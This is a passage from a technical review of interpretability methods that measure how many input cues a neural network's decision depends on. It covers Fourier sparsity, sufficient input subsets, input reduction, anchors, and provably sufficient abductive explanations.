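To find such combinations, Kang and colleagues hide, or *mask*, different sets of words and record the model's output each time. They then write the output as a *Fourier expansion*. For every set of cues *T* there is a pattern that equals +1 if the masked input retains an even number of the cues in *T*, and −1 if it retains an odd number. The output for any retained set *S* is a weighted sum of these patterns:

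*f*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| *F*(*T*).

The weight *F*(*T*) is the coefficient of the combination *T*. With *n* cues there are 2ⁿ coefficients, which together describe the output exactly for every mask. The expansion is *sparse* if most coefficients are close to zero, and *low-degree* if the large ones belong to combinations of few cues.

SPEX searches for the large coefficients without going through all of them. It can do this with tens of thousands of masks because it chooses them using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal. The table below shows results for DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews. *R*² is the share of the variation in the output across random masks that the recovered coefficients explain. The last column gives *R*² for LIME, which scores words one at a time.

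| Words in the review | Coefficients recovered | *R*² with combinations | *R*² with single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Eighty-two of the more than 2¹⁰²⁴ possible coefficients explain 71% of the variation. The sets usually had fewer than five words. As reviews get longer, both the number of coefficients and the share of variation they explain fall, so the smaller number doesn't mean that longer reviews are simpler. The fit was weaker when Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model, answered questions about a text, with *R*² ranging from 0.48 to 0.67 with words as cues and from 0.57 to 0.87 with sentences.

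Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also found, in *ProxySPEX*, that when a large combination of cues matters, smaller combinations within it tend to matter too. Using this pattern cuts the computation needed for the search by a factor of about ten. For 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, they took the combinations with the largest coefficients, removed one cue at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller combination also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did in more than 80% of cases. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set their method had extracted.

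These findings suggest that the outputs are simpler than they could have been, but this kind of simplicity is different from depending on few cues. The table illustrates the difference with some functions of eleven yes-or-no cues. The *mean dimension* is the average size of the combinations of cues, weighted by their squared coefficients.

| Function | Coefficients besides the constant | Mean dimension | Cues that can affect it |
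|---|---|---|---|
| Number of yes cues | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Whether that number is even | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| "Majority" | 1,024 | 2.7 | 11 |
| "Any yes" or "all yes" | 2,047 | 5.5 | 11 |
| "Best cue first" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither the number of cue combinations in a decision rule nor their size determines how many cues the decision depends on. Counting the yes cues involves no interactions and has a mean dimension as low as that of "best cue first", but it uses all eleven cues. Checking whether the count is even takes only one coefficient, although every cue affects the result on every input. "Any yes" needs all 2,047 coefficients, yet a single cue is enough to settle it on nearly every input.

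In *Efficient Estimation of the ANOVA Mean Dimension, with an Application to Neural Net Classification*, Hoyt and Owen (2020) measured the mean dimension of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Its scores for the ten digits, before the final step that turns them into probabilities, had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0. Most of the variation therefore came from single pixels and pairs. This result is equally compatible with a network that uses a handful of pixels and one that adds up small contributions from hundreds of them, as a compensatory rule would.

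Regrouping the coefficients can still give information about cues. Butler and colleagues list formulas for converting them into other scores, including a cue's *influence*, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of all combinations that contain it. The effective number of cues, calculated from the shares of influence, is 11 for "majority" and 1 for "best cue first". The two cues that had Shapley values of zero have nonzero influence, because squared coefficients cannot cancel.

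Sometimes the coefficients also set an upper limit on how many words the approximation uses. If each of the 82 combinations for the longest reviews has at most five words, together they include at most 410 of at least 1,024 words. The approximation then uses fewer than half of the words, although the others may account for some of the 29% of the variation it doesn't explain. Even this limit applies to reviews with about half of their words masked, because random masks hide about half of the words. The complete review is only one of the possible masks, so an approximation can fit the others well and still miss what the decision on the full text depends on.

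## Minimal sufficient subsets found by masking the input

A high attribution score is evidence that a cue matters, but someone still has to check that the top-scoring cues are enough to produce the decision. One can also search for a sufficient subset directly, by hiding some cues, running the network on the rest and checking whether the decision stays the same. Such searches usually mask a cue by replacing it with a fixed value, such as its average over the training data. This test is weaker than the definition of sufficiency in the first section, which requires the decision to stay the same whatever values the other cues take.

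### How the search works

The *sufficient input subsets* algorithm of Carter and colleagues needs nothing from the network except its outputs. It treats a decision as made when the network's confidence in a class reaches a threshold τ, which they set at 0.7 for handwritten digits. The steps are:

1. Mask each cue in turn, restoring it before trying the next, and note how far the confidence falls. Then permanently mask the cue whose loss does the least damage.
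2. Repeat with the cues that are left until every cue is masked.
3. Restore the cues in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored cues form a sufficient subset.
4. Set that subset aside by keeping its cues masked, and run steps 1 to 3 on the other cues. Stop when those cues together no longer reach τ.

Step 2 continues until no cues remain because the confidence can fall below τ and then recover as more cues are removed. A search that stopped the first time the confidence fell below τ could miss a smaller sufficient subset.

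The result is a collection of subsets that share no cues. Carter and colleagues want it to meet three criteria: every subset reaches τ by itself, no smaller part of a subset does, and the cues outside the collection don't reach τ even together.

The algorithm guarantees that each subset reaches τ and that the leftover cues do not. It only partly guarantees that each subset is minimal. Masking any single cue in a subset takes the confidence below τ, because the search had already masked the least damaging of those cues and found the confidence too low. But masking two cues at once might leave the confidence at or above τ. Suppose an input has three cues, and the decision holds only when all three are present or when cue 1 is present alone. Masking any one cue destroys the decision, so the three options tie. If the algorithm breaks the tie by masking cue 1 first, it reports all three cues,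 although cue 1 alone is enough.

With *p* cues, finding the first subset takes *p*(*p* + 1)/2 runs of the network for the masking steps, which is 66 runs for eleven cues. The number of runs needed to find *k* subsets grows in proportion to *p*²*k*. This is far fewer than trying every subset would take, but treating each pixel as a cue in a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would still require about 4 billion runs to find the first subset.

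### The four rules under the search

The table shows what the search returns for the four rules on the all-yes input. In the middle column, masking a cue sets it to "no". In the last column, yes is 1, no is 0, and masking sets a cue to 0.5, its average if both values are equally common. There, "any yes", "all yes" and "majority" require the cues to add up to at least 1, 11 and 6, respectively.

| Rule | Masked cues set to "no" | Masked cues set to 0.5 |
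|---|---|---|
| Any yes | 11 subsets of 1 cue | no subsets |
| All yes | 1 subset of 11 cues | 1 subset of 11 cues |
| Majority | 1 subset of 6 cues | 11 subsets of 1 cue |
| Best cue first | 1 subset of 1 cue | 11 subsets of 1 cue |

When masked cues turn to "no", the subset sizes match those of the smallest sufficient subsets in the first section. The collection can also distinguish rules whose subsets are the same size. "Any yes" and "best cue first" both have subsets of one cue, but only "any yes" has eleven of them. The search can miss minimal subsets, as it does for "majority". Once it has set six cues aside, the other five can't reach a majority, so it stops and returns only one of the 462 minimal subsets. It would return the same result for a rule that needs six particular cues and ignores the other five.

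Replacing cues with their average changes the results for three of the rules. A single yes and ten halfway values add up to 6, so one cue appears to be enough for "majority". Under "best cue first", halfway cues add equally to both sides, so any single yes decides the result, even if its cue has the smallest weight. Averaging removes the opposing values that a cue would otherwise have to outweigh. A higher threshold partly makes up for this. If "majority" needed a total of 8, the search would return subsets of five cues.

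The method finds no subsets for "Any yes" because the average input already totals 5.5, which is more than the rule needs. Carter and colleagues deliberately exclude such default decisions, because it is hard to say what in the input is responsible for an output that the average input would also get. They still prefer replacing masked inputs with average values to using random draws, which take more computation and give a different answer each time. In their networks, the two kinds of replacement changed the predictions by roughly the same amount.

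### Reviews and handwritten digits

Carter and colleagues tried the search on a network that predicts drinkers' ratings of a beer's aroma from the text of their reviews. They compared the subsets it found with subsets made from the highest-scoring words under integrated gradients, LIME and a method that masks one word at a time. With the same number of words, the subsets from these other methods often fell far short of the threshold. Reaching it took many more words, so a poor ranking inflates the count, as it does with effective complexity.

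One review contained three separate subsets, each enough for the network to predict a good aroma. In other reviews, the sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma often weren't enough to preserve the network's decision.

The subsets also differed between networks with similar accuracy. On handwritten 4s, the subsets for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while those for a network without such filters were pixels spread throughout the digit. The subsets from one network were usually insufficient for the other.

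### Confident decisions from about 25 pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) applied the search to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They used three designs of convolutional network (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16), replaced masked pixels with the average over all images, and set τ at 0.99. Among photographs that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average subset covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

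They then kept the last 5% of pixels to survive the masking in every photograph, about 51 pixels, and set the rest to zero. The original networks classified these fragments nearly as accurately as whole photographs. On fragments made of random pixels, they did no better than guessing. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on nothing but fragments. The accuracies, in percent on test images, were:

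| Network | Original, whole photographs | Original, selected 5% | Retrained, selected 5% | Retrained, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people who tried to classify 100 such fragments got 19.2% right on average, and 68.2% when half of the pixels were visible. People looking at whole photographs get roughly 94%. Other networks trained on whole photographs couldn't classify the fragments well either. On fragments that one ResNet18 classified with 94.8% accuracy, a second ResNet18 trained from a different random start got 25.8% right, VGG16 got 27.5% and ResNet20 got 29.2%.

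For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that masks 100 pixels at a time, using gradients to set the order. The Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the image on average to stay 90% confident. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. For a photograph of a pizza, the subset lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table.

The locations of these pixels are less reliable than their number. On CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from how the program broke ties between pixels whose removal mattered equally little. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties, the selected pixels moved towards the centre. On ImageNet the subsets also clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relies heavily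 on backgrounds. But this pattern may come partly from the search, because the faster search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original search selected different and equally sufficient pixels.

### Real patterns or unfamiliar inputs

One explanation for the tiny subsets is that the networks actually decide by tiny patterns. Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for when a network treats parts of an image that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class. Training could cause this, because using a pattern that reliably accompanies a class in the training photographs improves accuracy even if the pattern makes no sense to people.

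Another explanation is that the search produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. No CIFAR-10 photograph is 97% uniform grey, so the network's confidence on such an image may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary ones. There are also more than 10⁵¹ ways to choose 26 pixels out of 1,024, so some choices might produce high confidence by accident.

In the retraining experiment, new networks trained on the fragments reached 92.6% to 95.0% test accuracy, so the fragments contain information about the class. If the fragments were only quirks of one network, the new networks should have learned nothing that carried over to test images.

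However, the original network may not have relied on that information, because its own outputs guided the choice of pixels. For every test photograph, the search used the network's confidence on the whole image and kept the pixels that best preserved its answer. The choice of pixels can therefore reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the class, so a retrained network may reach high accuracy just from the locations of the missing pixels.

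Carter and colleagues' results for mixed pairs of networks are consistent with this concern. ResNet20 reached 94.9% accuracy when trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected, compared with 92.5% when trained on whole photographs. Those pixels are unlikely to be better evidence than the whole photograph unless the selection passes on ResNet18's answer. In all six mixed pairs, the network trained on the selected pixels came within two percentage points of the accuracy of the network that selected them. One could test this explanation by giving every kept pixel the same colour and training on the positions alone.

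The ImageNet results also show that retraining can reveal little about the original network. Given a random 10% of the pixels, the original Inception v3 classified less than 1% of images correctly. A new copy trained on random pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, not far below the 71.4% of a copy trained on selected pixels. The retrained network had learned to use information that the original could not use in that form.

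Networks trained on the selected CIFAR-10 fragments did badly on whole photographs, with accuracies of 21% for both ResNets and 42% for VGG16. This could mean that the fragments lack patterns that stand out in the whole image. But the accuracy could also be low because whole photographs differ as much from these networks' training data as fragments do from the original networks' training data.

Overconfidence explains only part of the small counts. When Carter and colleagues adjusted the networks so that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, the average subset grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. Subsets also grew when the networks were trained on photographs with a fifth of the pixels randomly set to zero. They suggest that such training disrupts the misleading patterns, but it also makes masked images more like the training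 data, which could also explain the increase.

The experiments show that about 25 pixels are enough when the rest of the image is grey and that the selected fragments carry information about the class, but not that 25 pixels determine the decision when the rest of the photograph is present. A subset that is sufficient whatever replaces the other pixels must be at least as large as the smallest subset that is sufficient when they are grey.

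Subset size is also an unreliable sign of a mistake. Carter and colleagues found larger subsets for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, even though the networks were less confident on the misclassified images. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared networks that included newer designs and reports larger subsets for misclassified images. It also reports that the size and position of the subsets differ between designs.

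### Cutting a question down to one word

Text classifiers behave similarly. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used *input reduction*, which repeatedly deletes the least important word, as measured by the gradient, as long as the prediction stays the same. To find shorter reduced inputs, they also tried deleting other words and kept the five most promising versions at each step.

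One of their networks answered questions about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla. Reducing the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did" left the answer unchanged and raised the confidence from 0.78 to 0.91. The table gives the average number of words left for three tasks and the accuracy of people who received the original or the reduced text. The last column is explained below.

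| Task | Words left | People, original text | People, reduced text | Words left after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 | 81% | 32% | 5.0 |
| Questions about an image | 2.3 | 76% | 41% | 2.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1.5 | 55–76% | 28–61% | 2.2 |

For the sentence task, the ranges cover three types of answer. When people compared the reduced texts with texts of the same length made by deleting words at random, they preferred each kind about half the time.

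These decisions may depend on more than two words, because the count includes only cues that the experimenter tried removing. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question and left the whole paragraph or image in place. A network that ignores the question and picks the likeliest answer from the paragraph would pass this test with one word of the question left, even if it weighed dozens of words in the paragraph.

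The order of removal can also be misleading. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" was the least important word by gradient, so the search removed it first. The question no longer specified a team, but the network gave the same answer with almost the same confidence. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the search deleted one other word. A word's importance depends on which words remain, which is why the algorithm of Carter and colleagues retests every remaining cue after each removal.

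Feng and colleagues attribute their results to the networks' overconfidence on inputs that make no sense. To reduce it, they trained the networks further to give uncertain predictions on reduced texts while still answering ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but the average length of reduced questions about a paragraph rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. If the original 2.3 had measured only how many words the network needs for ordinary questions, training it to be less certain on fragments should not have doubled the figure. Part of the figure therefore reflects how the network treats fragments, although the further training may also have changed how it answers complete questions.

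Two later methods address the problem through training. Vafa and Blei (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for the smallest set of earlier words from which a language model would predict the same next word. They first train the model briefly on incomplete texts so that its predictions from a few words are meaningful. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* trains networks to output a sufficient subset along with each prediction. On text, these subsets were larger than those found by Carter and colleagues' algorithm, but they preserved the prediction more reliably. They were also larger on average when training replaced the other words with random ones than when it used a fixed mask symbol.

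### How much context language models need

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models with much longer inputs. It measures the *minimal context length* of a prediction. This is the smallest number of most recent *tokens* (words or parts of words) from which the model still predicts the next token correctly, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of the predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

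This result covers only predictions that the models got right with confidence from the full text, which probably leaves out many of the hardest ones. The method can also overstate how many tokens a prediction needs, because it starts at 32 tokens and keeps every token in the window even if only a few matter.

Predictions needed more context when Vakilian and colleagues required the model's whole list of probabilities to stay nearly the same, instead of only requiring the same top token. Under their strictest requirement, shorter documents split into two groups, one in which a little recent text was enough and one in which the model needed nearly all the text. A model may need 50 tokens of context to identify the most likely next token and thousands to determine how likely the alternatives are, so anyone counting the tokens a decision depends on has to specify whether the decision is the top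 token or the whole list of probabilities.

*Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (Jia, Barr and Mechtaev, 2026) searches for a *minimal sufficient context*, meaning the parts of a program that a language model needs to fix a given bug. A context is sufficient if the model uses it to write a fix that passes the program's tests, and minimal if removing any single part makes the model fail. The search first looks for a sufficient combination of files and functions. It then tries removing whole files, then functions, then blocks of lines, and keeps only the removals that leave the model able to fix the bug.

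Jia and colleagues define success by whether the bug gets fixed, not by whether the output stays the same. A model may fail with the full context and succeed with part of it, because irrelevant code can distract it. They trained a small model on the contexts they had found so that it could shorten new ones. It cut the code to about a sixth of its length and raised the share of bugs that three larger models fixed by 5.0–9.2%. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) also finds that deleting parts of a prompt made of worked examples can improve a model's performance. These searches find the input that works best, and the model's decision on that input may differ from its decision on the full text.

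The length of a rewritten prompt is even further from a count of cues, because one new word can combine several cues from the original. Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, had language models rewrite 60 long prompts as briefly as possible. The rewritten prompts were 4% to 25% of the original length, depending on the model and method, and the outputs stayed similar in meaning.

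A bug can also have several sufficient contexts. Jia and colleagues give an example where either of two helper functions is enough for a correct fix.

### How many subsets a decision has

A decision with ten sufficient subsets of seven cues each may survive the loss of many cues, while a decision with only one such subset fails if any of its seven cues is lost. To see how often images have more than one sufficient subset, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into a grid of 49 patches. They looked for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's confidence in the full image when the other patches are blurred or set to zero. For the convolutional network VGG, ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the image, were enough for 80% of the images.

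They used *beam search*, which builds several promising sets in parallel by adding one patch at a time to each, instead of following a single order of removal. It found an average of 1.9 subsets per image when no two could share a patch and 4.5 when they could. The 1.9 average is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which 79% of images have only one subset when sharing is not allowed. Whichever figure is right, a search restricted to subsets that share no patches, like that of Carter and colleagues, would miss many alternatives.

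Shitole and colleagues put the minimal sufficient subsets at the top of a *structured attention graph*. Each step down the graph removes one patch and shows how much confidence remains.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, turned these graphs into statistics for 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a range of networks. Some were convolutional. Others were *transformers*, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all parts of the image. For each minimal sufficient subset, they removed patches one at a time and counted the partial subsets that kept at least half of the full image's confidence. The averages per image for some of the networks were:

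| Network | Minimal subsets found | Patches per subset | Partial subsets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

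The minimal sufficient subsets for VGG19 and Swin-T are similar in size, at 7.2 and 8.0 patches out of 49, but Swin-T has 22 times as many partial subsets that keep half the confidence. Removing a patch from a subset tends to destroy VGG19's decision but only weaken Swin-T's.

The size of that ratio calls for caution because nine subsets of eight patches have fewer than 2,300 smaller parts between them, so an average of 7,268 cannot come from typical images. Either a minority of images with much larger subsets dominates the average, or the procedure counts the same part more than once when it reaches that part by removing patches in different orders. In both cases, a slight difference in subset size can greatly change the count.

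### Disjunctive and compositional networks

Jiang and colleagues call a network *disjunctive* if any of several small groups of patches is enough to give it high confidence, as in a logical OR. They call it *compositional* if its confidence builds up from many patches, so that losing one lowers the confidence only a little. Suppose a subset of eight patches keeps 90% of the full confidence. If the network needs all eight, no smaller subset of them keeps 50%. If each patch contributes equally, all 92 subsets of five, six or seven patches keep at least 50%.

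Jiang and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time to find out what makes a network compositional. *Normalisation*, which rescales values inside a network to keep training stable, had the largest effect. *Batch normalisation* rescales each internal feature separately, using its values across a batch of images. *Layer normalisation* rescales the features of a single image together. In a version of ConvNeXt with smaller filters, switching from layer to batch normalisation reduced the number of partial subsets from 3,090 to 673. The number of minimal subsets stayed at 9.3, and their average size fell only from 6.6 to 6.5 patches. This comparison is more convincing than the one between VGG19 and Swin-T because differences in average size can't explain the drop in partial subsets.

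Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few large internal values dominate the prediction. They found that the strongest features were much more dominant in the networks that used it. Training can have a similar effect without changing the normalisation, since DeiT-S became far less compositional when it was trained to imitate a convolutional network.

They also tested whether the image regions that matter to one network are useful to another. They revealed the regions in order of importance and averaged the second network's confidence across the steps, on a scale from 0 for a fully blurred image to 1 for the complete one. Scores among the newer networks were around 0.8. This measure differs from the accuracies of 25.8–29.2% for the CIFAR-10 fragments, but the scores suggest that networks share more evidence when the cues are regions than when they are scattered pixels.

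A disjunctive network resembles "any yes" with groups of patches as cues. It is frugal in that one small group is sufficient for the decision, but removing that group may not change the decision because another group is also sufficient.

A network can be compositional without being compensatory. Suppose a network's confidence equals the share of the total weight that remains unmasked, and consider all 2,048 subsets of eleven cues. 1,024 subsets keep at least half of the confidence, both with the equal weights of "majority" and with the halving weights of "best cue first". The number is the same for any weights that rule out an even split, because exactly one of any two groups into which the cues are divided then has more than half of the weight. The count of partial subsets can therefore show that a network adds up its evidence, but not whether several weaker cues could outweigh a stronger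 one.

Masking doesn't show whether a network's decisions are compensatory, because it only removes evidence. Under "best cue first", the ten weaker cues can increase confidence but never outweigh the first cue when it favours a different answer. Testing whether decisions are compensatory therefore requires inputs in which the strongest cue favours one answer and the weaker cues favour another.

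## Sufficiency tested by sampling or by proof

Masking tests whether a set of cues is enough for a decision by fixing the other cues at a single setting, such as all grey or all average. A researcher can test this more strictly by drawing many random settings of the other cues and requiring the decision to stay the same in nearly all of them, or by proving that no allowed setting changes it. Random draws usually give shorter lists of cues than proofs do, and both lengths depend heavily on which values the other cues may take.

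### Anchors

An *anchor* is a rule of the form "if these cues have these values, the network almost always gives this output". In an example from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a network judged "This movie is not bad" to be positive, and the anchor was the presence of the words "not" and "bad".

To test a rule, they hold the cues it mentions and resample the rest. In text, random words of the same part of speech replace the free words, with similar words more likely. In a table, the free columns come from another row of the data. In an image, another photograph covers the free regions. The *precision* of a rule *A* for a network *f* and an input *x* is

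prec(*A*) = P[ *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) ],

where *z* is a random altered input that satisfies *A*. The rule is an anchor if *x* satisfies it and its precision is at least a threshold τ, which they set at 0.95. The *coverage* of a rule is the probability that a random altered input satisfies it. Among rules that are precise enough, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, which tends to be one with few conditions.

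In its simplest form, the search builds the rule one condition at a time.

1. Start with an empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Make a candidate rule for each unused cue by adding that cue's present value as a condition.
3. Estimate the precision of the candidates from altered inputs and keep the best one.
4. Stop if its precision is at least τ with high confidence. Otherwise, return to step 2.

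Testing every candidate equally often in step 3 would waste runs of the network on candidates that are clearly worse. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a method for *multi-armed bandits*, the problem of finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The program keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest estimate and whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound, and stops when the intervals allow the second to be better than the first by at most a small tolerance. Under "majority" on the all-yes input, all the candidates in a round are equally precise, so the sampling would not stop without the tolerance.

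Adding conditions one at a time can fail when cues matter only in combination. Suppose the output is yes when cues 1 and 2 have the same value, and the other nine cues do nothing. If free cues are yes half the time, precision is 0.5 whether the search holds neither of these cues fixed or just one. The first round therefore gives no reason to prefer cue 1 to an irrelevant cue, and the search never removes a condition it has added. The full version of the algorithm keeps ten rules at a time. With eleven cues, at least one of these rules must contain cue 1 or cue 2, so the next round finds the pair. With hundreds of cues, all ten rules might contain only irrelevant cues, so the next round might miss the pair.

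On real data, the anchors were about as precise as intended. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for a small network trained on three tabular datasets, on income, reoffending and loans, and tested them on people the network had not seen. Average precision was between 93.4% and 96.7%. Coverage was much lower, at 7.6% for income, 1.1% for reoffending and 16.6% for loans, so a typical anchor described the network's behaviour for a small part of the population.

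Anchors also get longer when a decision is close. When a model gave one person a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor had nine of a possible twelve conditions, because almost any change to the person's details reversed the prediction.

### The same rule with anchors of different lengths

The "majority" rule on the all-yes input shows how much an anchor's length depends on the resampling. With *k* cues held at yes, the decision stays the same if at least 6 − *k* of the other 11 − *k* cues are resampled as yes. The table gives the number of cues an anchor needs at τ = 0.95.

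| Chance that a free cue is yes | Cues needed | Precision | Precision with one cue fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.953 | 0.922 |

At 80%, the output is yes in 98.8% of samples even with no cues held fixed. A report that the decision has a one-cue anchor would be correct at 70%, but it would mostly reflect how often the samples favour a yes. The rule is the same in every case, so an anchor's length depends on the sampling distribution as well as the network.

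A published description of the sampling may not match the software that people run. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, examined the official program for text and found that, by default, it replaces each free word with a meaningless placeholder with probability 1/2. Each free word therefore stays in place in about half of the samples, so the test can miss a word that the decision needs. The program also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage.

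For example, suppose a classifier outputs "positive" only if a review contains both "good" and "cheap", and a review contains "good" five times and "cheap" once. All five copies of "good" disappear in only one of 32 samples. Keeping only "cheap" fixed therefore gives a precision of 0.969, so the anchor has one word although the classifier requires two. Lopardo and colleagues prove that anchors can omit necessary words in this way if the words occur often enough.

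For images, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that their samples are unrealistic and that anchors for different images can't be compared. Their samples for a photograph of a beagle included dogs underwater and dogs with human bodies, many of which the network still classified as beagles with high confidence. The test can show which parts of the dog are enough for that classification, but it would be unwise to treat the average anchor length over many photographs as the number of cues the network uses.

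### The difficulty of finding the smallest subset

The search for anchors isn't guaranteed to find the shortest one. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) show in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that this limit applies to algorithms in general. They call a set of cues *δ-relevant* if holding those cues fixed keeps the output the same with probability at least δ when every other cue is yes or no with equal probability. An anchor is defined the same way, except that one can choose any distribution for the other cues.

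Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most *k* cues exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some property. Solving an NP^PP problem means searching for a proof that can only be checked by solving PP problems. Here the search is over subsets of cues, and the check is over settings of the cues left free.

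Sampling makes the check much easier. By a standard inequality, estimating the precision of one subset to within *t*, with a probability of error of at most γ, takes

*M* = ln(2/γ) / (2*t*²)

random inputs. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 runs, whether the input has eleven cues or a million. The search over subsets remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1 − α) of the smallest size, where *d* is the number of cues and α is any positive number. Returning all *d* cues is never wrong by more than a factor of *d*, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm can guarantee little more than that. This holds even if the algorithm may treat subsets slightly below the required probability as good enough.

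These theorems cover all functions that a network could compute, and the problem may be easier for trained networks. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an efficient method for linear models, which add up weighted cues and compare the total with a threshold. Its result is for a probability very close to the requested one. If the free cues are yes or no with equal probability, one can add cues in order of how strongly they support the decision. All four eleven-cue rules are linear in this sense, so their counts are easy to find.

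Even for a linear model, guaranteeing an output can require fixing far more cues than making it almost certain. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 yes/no cues. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the output is yes if the weights of the yes cues total at least 1,250. When every cue is yes, fixing only the first and setting the rest at random keeps the output at yes with a probability of at least 0.999999, because about 500 of the other 999 cues will be yes and only 250 are needed. A guarantee requires fixing the first cue and any 250 others, for a total of 251.

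If the cues vary independently, the decision really depends on one cue, and the other 250 are a technicality. But if all 999 weak cues record the position of one switch that is off half the time, holding the first cue fixed preserves the decision only half the time.

### Proofs that cover every allowed value

An *abductive explanation* is a provably sufficient subset in the sense of the first section, except that researchers usually limit how far the free cues may move. The standard way to find a minimal one is to remove cues and verify:

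1. Start with all cues held at their present values.
2. Release one cue and use a program called a *verifier* to check whether any allowed values of the released cues change the decision.
3. If the verifier proves that none do, leave the cue free. Otherwise, hold it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the remaining cues.

One pass produces a minimal subset, provided the verifier always gives a definite answer. Releasing more cues only adds ways to change the decision, so a cue that the search had to keep is still necessary after the search releases others. In contrast, holding more cues fixed can lower precision and the confidence scores used in masking. For example, if the decision is a majority vote and six cues are yes and five are no, holding one of the no cues fixed makes a yes less likely.

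The verifier can't try every value of a pixel, so it works with ranges. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* with a tiny network whose three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. Its score is 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To test whether inputs 2 and 3 are sufficient, they let input 1 take any value from 0 to 1. One internal unit computes 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives bounds of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so class 2 always scores higher and inputs 2 and 3 are sufficient.

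Input 3 is sufficient alone, but a rough calculation can fail to prove it. Bassan and colleagues speed up verification by merging internal units that behave similarly, which makes the network smaller but the ranges wider. With three units merged into one and only input 3 held fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. Because they overlap, they don't show whether the decision is safe. With only two units merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that input 3 is enough. A search that stopped at the rougher version would report two cues instead of one.

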